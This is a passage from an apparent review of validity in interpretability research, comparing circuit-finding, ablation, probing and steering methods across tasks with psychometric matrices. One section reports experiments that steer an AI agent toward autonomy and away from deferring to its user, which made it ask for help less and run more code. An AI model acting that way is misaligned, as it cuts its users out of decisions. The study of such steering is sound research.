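Psychologists have had a similar argument. In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defined a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a correlation between two tests is at most indirect evidence of validity, because both tests might respond to something else. *Valid for What?* calls the causal approach prominent but doubts that it can make validity independent of context. That doubt seems relevant to networks, where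 a patching score might track a mechanism on template sentences and something else on ordinary text.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure based on intervention. The researcher derives a prediction from the claimed mechanism, registers the criterion for success before generating any test data, and tests the prediction blind on new models. The researcher then alters weights or fixes activations at chosen values, with controls, and checks how the effect changes with the size of the intervention. These interventions can provide evidence that a correlation cannot, such as a behaviour that grows steadily as the researcher strengthens a component. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data.

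However, interventions are also methods with their own assumptions. Mean ablation shows how much a head matters in normal operation only if the average activity is a harmless replacement and no other head compensates. The IOI circuit's backup name movers violate the second condition, and the circuit's much lower scores under other types of ablation cast doubt on the first. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites the underlying work by Miller and colleagues for the conclusion that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

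Statisticians call such conditions identification assumptions, because they must hold before a measured effect can support the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in ten mechanistic interpretability papers from four methodological strands. None had a section on them. The papers tended to present faithfulness, ablation effects and similar scores as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, so the audit does not show how common the problem is in the field. A second audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30, had similar results, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules.

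Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A matrix can help with the stress test because the scores it correlates can be causal effects. For example, two of its methods can be mean ablation and resample ablation. If their IOI scores correlate no more strongly with each other than one method's IOI scores do with the other's greater-than scores, the claim that particular heads perform IOI depends on what replaces the ablated activations.

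Low agreement between a causal method and an observational one is harder to interpret. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces connections in the IOI circuit without intervening, and compares them with those Wang and colleagues found by path patching, which tests one connection at a time. The paper notes that the two methods need not agree, because a component can contribute a lot to an output without being necessary for it. Contribution and necessity are then separate traits, and if a matrix combines them, two sound methods will appear to contradict each other.

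## Experiments that cross tasks with circuit-finding methods

Some recent experiments contain much of the data that a multitrait-multimethod matrix of circuits would need. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two attribution methods to look for circuits for six tasks in five language models. They wanted to test two properties that the usual ablation experiments leave out. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that the same parts of the network appear across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks.

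The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. Li and Subramani ran each experiment at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the finer level, the units are single neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208.

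### How EAP-IG and RelP score a component

Both methods use pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted so that the right answer changes. For IOI, the corrupted prompt swaps the two names. The output of interest is the log-probability of the clean prompt's answer.

Plain attribution patching relies on a single gradient, so it can miss an important component if that gradient is close to zero at the clean prompt. The network may be so sure of its answer that a slight change to the component has no effect, although a large one would. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averages the gradient over several points between the prompts:

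1. Run the network on both prompts and save the component's activity on each.
2. Blend the two prompts' input vectors at five points, from fully corrupted to four-fifths clean.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activity.
4. Average the five gradients and multiply by the difference in activity.

score = (corrupted activity − clean activity) · (average gradient)

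Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one gradient, taken at the corrupted prompt. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but modifies the backward pass, where it treats the attention pattern and the normalisation scale as constants, replaces each activation function with a fixed multiplier, and halves the gradient wherever an MLP block multiplies two signals together. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among earlier parts of the network while keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

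The two methods therefore use the same prompts, output measure and difference in activity, and differ only in their gradients. Because they are so similar, agreement between them would be weak evidence of validity, but disagreement would be a serious problem.

### From single prompts to a task circuit

Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the highest-scoring units. They varied the share kept from 1% to 30%, and their main results use 10%. A task's consensus circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over prompts. For example, if 21 of the 24 units in a prompt's circuit are in the consensus circuit, the share for that prompt is 88%.

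Median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP for whole components, but 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. Reuse has the same weakness as reliability, because a procedure that selected the same circuit for every task would score very well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure.

### A partial matrix

The results fit into a multitrait-multimethod matrix if the tasks are the traits and the attribution methods are the methods. Li and Subramani compare two of this matrix's cells but do not arrange their results this way themselves. All overlaps are Jaccard indices.

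| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, across examples (median reuse) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.12 at most |
| Different tasks, both RelP | about 0.38 | 0.12 at most |
| Different tasks, different methods | not reported | not reported |

The component circuits fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion with both methods. EAP-IG's circuit for addition is more similar to EAP-IG's circuit for another task than to RelP's circuit for addition. Differences in circuit size are too small to explain the gap between 0.56 and 0.23. In Qwen3 4B, for example, the addition circuit has about 100 components under EAP-IG and 67 under RelP, so the index for those two circuits could have been as high as 0.67.

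An overlap of 0.56 is also high compared with overlaps within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. The comparison is rough because those figures are for connections, which usually overlap less than components do.

Much of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP concerns MLP blocks. In the base Gemma model, EAP-IG's circuit for IOI is 95% MLP blocks, while RelP's is 81% attention heads. A researcher who used only one method could therefore reach a different conclusion about which components perform IOI, depending on the method chosen.

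The low agreement may be partly due to the 10% cut-off. The scores themselves correlated at 0.36 on average, and at 0.39 to 0.61 in the two Llama models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also found that many methods rank the known IOI heads in GPT-2 in largely the same order. They disagreed about one head, which several methods scored highly but which EAP-IG's close relatives and even direct causal interventions ranked near the bottom. Methods may agree on most of a well-studied circuit and still disagree on the rest of the network.

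For neurons, the third criterion seems to hold, because 0.16 is above the average overlap between tasks. The two ARC tasks are an exception, overlapping by 0.35 to 0.56, but they come from the same benchmark. However, the neuron circuits describe very little of what happens on any one prompt. In the base Gemma model, a single prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average consensus circuit has 2,242. Most of the neurons that the method selects on a typical prompt are therefore not the ones that distinguish one task from another.

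The missing row is the baseline of the matrix, and the second criterion cannot be tested without it. If EAP-IG's addition circuit overlapped with RelP's IOI circuit at 0.23, the agreement between methods on addition would reflect only a shared preference for certain components. If that overlap were 0.05, about the chance level, most of the agreement would be specific to the task. Li and Subramani already have the necessary circuits, and with six tasks they could make 30 such comparisons per model without rerunning any network.

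### What ablation adds

Overlap shows only which components two circuits have in common. To find out whether a circuit matters more for its own task, Li and Subramani set its activity to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Their specificity gap for a task is:

gap = (drop from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average drop from ablating the other five circuits)

For component circuits, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating the circuit for one task did about as much damage to another task as to its own. For neuron circuits, the gaps were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP, although ablating the IOI neurons left IOI accuracy unchanged. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

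The gap varied between models, which the averages don't show. With RelP, it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. With EAP-IG, it was about 1 point in the Gemma models, so RelP found somewhat specific circuits on the same tasks and networks where EAP-IG did not.

Any large ablation does some damage, so Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define a circuit's necessity as the accuracy lost by ablating it minus the accuracy lost by ablating the control, divided by the original accuracy. Average necessity for component circuits was .56 with EAP-IG and .11 with RelP.

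The EAP-IG figure is less convincing than it looks, because a proper control is often impossible. EAP-IG's addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Ablating that circuit removes every MLP block, which would probably ruin performance on any task. This could also explain why the specificity gap is so small, since two ablations that each destroy most of the network's abilities will do similar damage. RelP's circuits in the Gemma models contain at most half of the MLP blocks, so a matched control is possible, but the necessity of those circuits was only .11 and .08.

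Smaller ablations partly avoid this problem. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components they share and those that belong to only one, using a stricter definition that requires a component to appear on every prompt. Most component circuits in these models were not specific to their task. Ablating the components exclusive to a task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks.

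Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, on the base Gemma model, they found that features behave much like neurons. The accuracy drop from own-task ablation exceeded the drop from other-task ablation by 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

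Results on IOI show why consistency across prompts can mislead. Ablating the 256 features that most IOI prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. However, the second ablation removed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, so its greater effect may come partly from removing more of them.

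### Method bias or shared machinery

The high overlap between circuits for different tasks may be method variance, with the attribution method tending to select certain components whatever the task, or it may occur because the tasks really use the same components.

EAP-IG clearly favours MLP blocks in the Gemma models. Each model has 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit holds 24 components. If a method filled all 24 places with MLP blocks, any two of its circuits would share at least 22 of them, for a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. EAP-IG comes close to this. Its circuits for different tasks in these models overlapped at 0.62 to 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

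But a preference for MLP blocks may be justified. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do work that every task depends on, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. In the base Llama model, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern for heads that are inactive on an input. Another attended to the task-relevant tokens: the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. A general-purpose head like this would belong in the circuit for each task.

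If the overlap comes from shared machinery, related tasks should overlap more than unrelated ones, whereas a pure method bias would affect all pairs alike. The data partly fit this prediction. The two ARC tasks had the highest overlap among component circuits, at 0.76 to 0.96. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compared circuits for operations on strings of symbols and found overlaps of 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs, but 0.36 to 0.42 among the similar operations of reversing, swapping and shifting. However, appending and prepending overlapped almost as much, and the model performed poorly on both, so a shared weakness may also make circuits look alike. Hanna and colleagues found a high overlap between a task about categories of things and tasks about countries and their capitals.

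Comparing circuits by neuron rather than by MLP block provides a second test, because two tasks can use the same block but different neurons inside it, in which case they don't share a mechanism. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, which suggests that this happens often. Li and Subramani note that earlier studies took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether those components matter for every task. For example, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

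The most direct test is to use a second attribution method, because both methods should detect real shared machinery. In the simple model of trait and method variance, related traits can raise the overlap between tasks no higher than 0.23, the overlap between different methods on the same task. At least 0.33 of EAP-IG's 0.56, and at least 0.15 of RelP's 0.38, would then be method variance. These figures are rough because the model describes correlations, not Jaccard indices, and ignores the possibility that a network contains several equally good circuits for one task, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found. Still, the low agreement between two such similar methods makes it unlikely that shared machinery explains all of the overlap. Shared machinery and method bias probably both contribute, with method bias strongest for EAP-IG in the Gemma models.

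### A nearly complete matrix for judging tasks

Most studies that compare many tasks use only one method, so they fill only the same-method cells. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) extracts every circuit with EAP-IG, then measures the overlap between circuits and how well the network performs one task when only another task's circuit is intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for different tasks in six models and tests whether they fall into four cognitive domains. It also checks whether the pattern is the same in each model. This check resembles Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, but a bias in the attribution method could produce the same pattern in all six models.

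Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full matrix in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied how language models grade text, on tasks that include judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B) and which of two answers is better (RewardBench). Their main method, PEAP, is a version of edge attribution patching that tracks positions in the text. They repeated the analysis with LRPEAP, which differs from PEAP only in the backward pass, where it uses rules like those of RelP.

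The following table rearranges the component overlaps for one model, Gemma-3-12B, into a multitrait-multimethod matrix, using the 200 highest-scoring connections in each circuit. The arrangement is again this report's, not the original paper's.

| | Overlap of components |
|---|---|
| Same task, PEAP and LRPEAP | .47 (CoLA), .58 (MNLI), .51 (STS-B), .47 (RewardBench) |
| Different tasks, both PEAP | .61 (CoLA and MNLI), .62 (MNLI and STS-B), .49 (CoLA and RewardBench) |
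| Different tasks, both LRPEAP | .62, .65, .66 (same pairs) |
| Different tasks, different methods | not reported |

Every same-task value is lower than the different-task values involving that task, so the third criterion fails here too. The result for connections is more mixed. The connections that PEAP and LRPEAP found for MNLI overlapped at .56, which is higher than any overlap between tasks under PEAP (.16 to .42). Under LRPEAP, the tasks overlapped at .52 to .57, so most of the same-task values are lower.

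Feldhus and colleagues also measured reliability by splitting the prompts in half and finding a circuit from each half. For CoLA, the two halves agreed on only 35% of their connections, and PEAP and LRPEAP agreed on 28%, so much of the disagreement between methods on this task may be noise. Psychologists have a standard correction for this problem. For STS-B, the two halves agreed on 77% and the methods on 43%, so noise is a less plausible explanation. Both comparisons are approximate because the reliabilities are for circuits of 100 connections, while the agreement between methods is for circuits of 200.

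Comparing PEAP and LRPEAP with a third method, ACDC, shows how much their similarity matters. ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output too much, so it does not rely on gradients. Feldhus and colleagues ran all three methods on MNLI with ten pairs of prompts. Agreement on connections between PEAP and LRPEAP was .31 in one model and .21 in the other, while ACDC's agreement with each of them was .02 to .05. Even these lower figures were several times the chance level, but a researcher who compared only the two gradient methods would have greatly overestimated the convergent validity of the circuits.

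Feldhus and colleagues interpret the overlap between tasks as shared machinery. They define a "latent evaluator" as the components that appear both when the model rates a text from 1 to 5 and when it answers a yes-or-no question about the same text, which is a sensible way to separate a judgement from its format. Zeroing these components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it harmed scores on most knowledge tests no more than zeroing a random set of the same size did.

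That comparison provides only limited evidence of discriminant validity because the random ablations were also very destructive. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the evaluator reduced accuracy on simple factual questions from 44.7% to 4.7%, and random ablation reduced it to 3.4%. Ablating the evaluator therefore impaired much more than judgement. Circuits for checking factual claims also included about half to two-thirds of the evaluator's components in Qwen2.5-7B and about 80% to 90% in Gemma-3-12B. Checking a claim may itself require judgement, in which case the matrix needs another task that doesn't require it.

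None of these studies fills every cell of the matrix, because none reports overlaps between circuits found for different tasks by different methods. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from more than one method across tasks, but they chose only one circuit per task, the smallest that reproduced at least 85% of the network's performance. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of task and method.

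### Deciding whether two circuits match

The values in a matrix also depend on how the researcher compares two circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers they trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. Four tasks require one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and five combine several rules. They trained ordinary (dense) networks and sparse ones, in which some or most of the weights must be zero, then asked whether a dense network and one with 75% zero weights have the same circuits.

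They extracted three kinds of graph from each network. The core circuit is a compact set of neurons and attention outputs that preserves the network's predictions when everything else is ablated. The extended support graph adds the parts that read, route and write information. The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest set they tested that keeps the prediction error within a chosen limit.

To compare attention heads, Sheng and Fu counted the selected connections through each head and took the ten heads with the most. The overlap between the dense and sparse networks' top tens, which could be evidence of a common circuit, depended largely on how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same count, and taking tied heads in numerical order tended to select the same head numbers in both networks, giving an overlap of 0.666. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028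 with the same graphs and counts.

A test against chance did not reveal the problem, because random sets of heads overlapped at only 0.199 and the original result seemed highly significant (p < 0.001). Networks with 90% zero weights gave a better warning sign, since they overlapped at about 0.95 even from different random starting points. Head numbers are arbitrary, so independently trained networks would not be expected to overlap this much. EAP-IG and RelP produce continuous scores, which rarely tie, but any method that counts connections or votes could have the same flaw.

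Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer, type and role. The overlap was 0.163. Whether this exceeds chance depends on the baseline. One that drew all groups with equal probability gave 0.126 (p = 0.04), while one that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155 (p = 0.32). An adaptation of EAP-IG to single weights, which produced no ties among the top ten heads, gave an overlap of 0.006, close to chance.

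The two networks may work similarly despite these low values, because overlap counts only matching heads or connections, and a head in one network may do the same job as a differently numbered head in the other. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both networks followed the same general route, from early reading through a selection step to a late attention output, but used different components.

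Other properties of the circuits were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training procedures by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how the graph represents attention. In the base Gemma model, EAP-IG and RelP agreed much better on Li and Subramani's summary measures (correlations of .92 for reuse and .87 for the specificity gap) than on which units belong to a circuit. A claim about a circuit's size or consistency can therefore hold under a change of method that would overturn a claim about its members. Size claims are not always stable either, since tightening the error limit from 0.08 to 0.04 changed the ranking of the training procedures.

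The choice of graph also affects how specific a circuit appears. For each combined task, Sheng and Fu kept the circuits for its constituent rules and ablated the rest of the network. As controls, they kept circuits for the wrong rules or random components of a similar size. In the dense network, the core circuits preserved 92.6% of correct predictions with the right rules, 77.4% with the wrong rules and 29.8% with random components. About three-quarters of the advantage over random components was therefore not specific to the rules, which Sheng and Fu attribute partly to the format that all the proofs share. With the fixed-loss pruning graph, the figures were 93.7%, 89.3% and 13.3%, and the non-specific share of the advantage rose to about 95%.

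Ablating the components that appear only in a combined task's circuit is a stricter test of specificity. In the network with 75% zero weights after reinforcement learning, this reduced accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. The effect was less consistent in other networks. In the dense one, removing nearly 54,000 such components from the circuit for a task that combines "and" with "or" did not change accuracy on that task.

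## Experiments that measure several traits by probing, steering and behaviour

A common claim is that a concept or disposition corresponds to a direction in a network's activation space. Researchers can test such a claim by three methods: reading the direction (measuring how far the activations extend along it), steering with it, and observing the network's behaviour without intervention. If honesty corresponds to a direction, the network should behave more honestly when the reading is high, and steering should make it more honest without making it, for example, more formal.

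### Five traits of an AI agent

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, as an agent that can search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The five traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to try uncertain approaches) and deference. Yap built a steering vector for each trait in four steps:

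1. Write pairs of prompts, one that should bring out the trait and one that should suppress it (1,520 pairs in all).
2. Run the model on the prompts and use an SAE to turn its activations into feature strengths.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from these strengths.
4. Multiply each feature's direction in activation space by the probe's weight for that feature, and add up the results.

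The sum is a vector of 2,048 numbers, the width of the model's activations. Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks with and without each vector and scored its behaviour from its tool calls. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help and as deferent otherwise. The tool-use score is the number of other tool calls, the persistence score is the number of turns, and the risk score is the share of calls that run code or write files.

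Each column of the table gives the effects of adding one vector at twice its basic strength. The effects are in Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. Bold marks a vector's effect on its own trait.

| Behaviour score | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
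| Tool use | 1.00 | **0.62** | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | **−0.52** | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | **0.40** | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | **−0.52** |

The entries are effects, not correlations, but the bold ones serve as the same-trait, different-method values and the others as the baseline. Discriminant validity is poor because every vector makes the model ask for help less often, and none affects its own trait more than all the others. Yap concluded that the model has a single agency axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone, rather than five separate traits.

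The scoring explains part of this result. Autonomy and deference are scored from the same observation with the sign reversed, so a vector's effects on them are always equal in size, and neither the autonomy nor the deference vector could have affected its own trait the most. A model that does nothing also scores as autonomous. According to Yap, the persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed requests for help without adding other actions, yet they have the largest autonomy effects in the table. Yap acknowledges the overlap between autonomy and deference but argues that the tool-use and risk scores show the same pattern. This holds for three of the vectors, but the persistence and risk vectors had no significant effect on tool use.

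Two of the bold values have the wrong sign, since the persistence vector shortened the runs and the deference vector made the model less deferent. The prompts may explain the second case. They defined deference as taking instructions literally and not challenging the user, whereas the behavioural score counts requests for help. An agent that takes instructions literally might well ask for help less often, so the two methods probably measured different things.

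The vectors produced different kinds of action. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at triple strength, 88% were web searches. This is some evidence of discrimination that the five scores did not show, although the vectors were applied at different strengths.

### Why small cosines are weak evidence

Yap also measured the cosine between each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The largest cosine among the ten pairs was 0.086, between autonomy and risk calibration. Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so these small cosines are weak evidence that the five traits are separate.

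To see why, take a vector of length 1 with d numbers in it. The squares of the numbers add up to 1, so their average is 1/d, and a typical number has a size of about 1/√d. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction behaves like one of these numbers:

typical cosine by chance ≈ 1 ÷ √2,048 ≈ 0.022

The largest cosine among ten pairs of random directions would usually be about 0.04. Yap's largest cosine is about twice that, so the vectors are, if anything, slightly more alike than random ones.

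Noise also pushes cosines towards zero. If two vectors each have a cosine of c with the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is c². When c is 0.3, that is only 0.09, so five poor estimates of one trait could look much like Yap's five vectors. Yap could check how reliable each vector is by building it twice from separate halves of the prompts. If the two autonomy vectors had a cosine of 0.9, noise in the autonomy vector would be unlikely to explain its cosine of 0.086 with the risk vector. Most of the pairs also come from different layers, and Yap warns that cosines between layers are hard to interpret.

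The same arithmetic may explain how nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects on behaviour. Each may have a modest component along a direction that controls asking for help, while the rest of the vector has little effect. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activations of four language models was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. These directions varied with the text.

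Two measures of the same trait can also have a small cosine. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions that each almost perfectly distinguish questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The cosine between them was only 0.11, so a researcher who took a small cosine as a sign of separate traits would have counted one trait as two.

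Galeone and colleagues also compared a detection direction with one that makes the model refuse to answer. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and they describe this similarity as a small but reproducible property of language models. However, they built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words, and the word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but they differ on "It", which one promotes and the other opposes. If the weights for different words were orthogonal and equally long, the shared words alone would produce a cosine of about 0.11. The agreement across models may therefore come largely from using the same lists each time.

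### Sixteen questionnaire subscales

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) comes closer to a psychologist's matrix. Its traits are 16 subscales from seven questionnaires answered by 272 Taiwanese students, and include loneliness, life satisfaction, positive and negative mood, and the Big Five personality traits. In the main experiment, a language model receives one student's answers to one questionnaire and answers the others as that student would. The scores therefore vary across people, as Campbell and Fiske's did. However, because the traits belong to the students, the experiment tests what a network infers about a person rather than the network's own traits.

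Hsu and colleagues correlated the students' subscales with each other to get a 16 by 16 matrix, then looked for the same pattern in 14 versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by several methods:

- *Behaviour:* They built a corresponding matrix from the answers that the model gave.
- *Probes:* They trained probes to predict the students' real answers from the model's activations just before it answered, and correlated the predictions.
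- *Contrastive directions:* They gave the model profiles with every answer on one subscale at its maximum or its minimum and the other answers random. The difference between the average activations is the direction for that subscale, and the matrix consists of the cosines between directions.

The table shows two of the models, each before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The slope measures the size of the correlations relative to the students' own, so a slope above 1 means the model's correlations are generally larger. The r values measure how closely the pattern of correlations in each matrix matches the pattern in the students' matrix.

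| | Behaviour: slope | Probes: slope | Probes: r | Contrastive directions: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 1.53 | 1.77 | .84 | .66 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 1.28 | 1.70 | .82 | .13 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.35 | 1.70 | .83 | .37 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.00 | 1.63 | .82 | −.06 |

The two internal methods give conflicting results for the base models. A researcher using only probes would conclude that instruction tuning hardly changes how the network organises these traits, while one using only contrastive directions would conclude that the base models have almost no such organisation.

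Both methods affect the results. The probes are trained on the students' answers, so their predictions can reflect the human pattern in the training data. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled the students' scores in one version of the analysis, the slope was still .70 on average, compared with 1.96 for the real data. In activations they simulated from known correlations, the probes inflated the slope from its true value of 1 to between 1.03 and 1.56, and did so most in the noisiest data. For the contrastive directions, they chose the layer that gave the best match in each model. Choosing the layer by a fixed rule instead lowered the highest r from .66 to .51.

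Even the exaggeration in behaviour depends on a correction for reliability. Unreliable questionnaires lower the students' correlations, which raises the model's slope. After correction, the larger models still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for whole questionnaires, but slopes of .62 to .92 for the 16 subscales, some of which have only two questions. Hsu and colleagues argue that the subscale correction is too large, because reliability estimates from two questions are poor.

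Hsu and colleagues produced a fourth matrix by steering the model with a direction for each subscale and recording how its answers changed on all 16. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the pattern of these changes weakly matched the students' matrix when the directions came from probe weights (r = .28, p = .009). The match was not significant with contrastive directions, which they tested for nine subscales (r = .14, p = .22). They call the steering exploratory and do not claim that any of these directions produces the model's answers.

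The design fills the different-trait, same-method cells for behaviour, probes and contrastive directions. Comparing whole matrices then tests Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, that the traits should be related in the same way whatever the method. The same-trait, different-method values are missing. Two methods could agree that lonely people are less satisfied with life and still disagree about which students are lonely. Hsu and colleagues could check this by correlating the loneliness scores from the model's answers with those from the probes across the 272 students. The steering experiment measured whether the loneliness direction changes answers about loneliness, but the reported r excludes those diagonal entries. The closest published figure is for the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, where the probes' predictions correlated .29 on average with the students' real scores. That figure does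 not compare the probes with another interpretability method.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Testing many concepts makes it easier to judge whether tools that detect concepts well also steer well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and scored detection and steering separately. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above a text without it, so .5 is chance. For steering, a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

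| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .929 | .894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | .938 | .543 |
| Difference in means | .942 | .239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | .695 | .165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | .917 | .157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | .712 | .127 |
| Principal component analysis | .652 | .105 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
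| Supervised steering vector | .912 | .026 |

The rank correlation between the detection and steering columns, which Wu and colleagues do not report, is .33. With nine methods, it would have to be about .7 to be distinguishable from chance. The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. Choosing an SAE feature by how well it detects a concept greatly improves detection but does not improve steering. The supervised steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained to make the model write about the concept, detects it well but steers worst of all.

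AxBench has many traits and many methods but few different-trait cells. The detection test includes some difficult texts that use a related word in another sense, which provides a little discriminant evidence. The steering test checks for the intended concept but not for others, so a baseball vector that also brought up every other sport would score just as well unless the text became irrelevant or clumsy.

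A newer result on the same benchmark is more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled each SAE feature with the tag its activity predicts best, using the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. They then removed features with little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, though worse than prompting. Performance dropped only modestly without filtering for influence on the output, so features chosen purely for detection also steered well.

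This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found no benefit from choosing features by detection. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues started with a concept and took the best feature available, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the matches and kept the best. Jørgensen and Hansen's result therefore describes concepts that the SAE captures unusually well. Their concepts may also be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

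### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

A probe detects a concept and a steering vector changes it, so the two should often point in different directions. Suppose a network has two activations, where the first is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Changing the concept changes only the first activation, so the steering direction that imitates this change is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second activation, which might affect the rest of the network in ways unrelated to the concept.

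Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × Δμ

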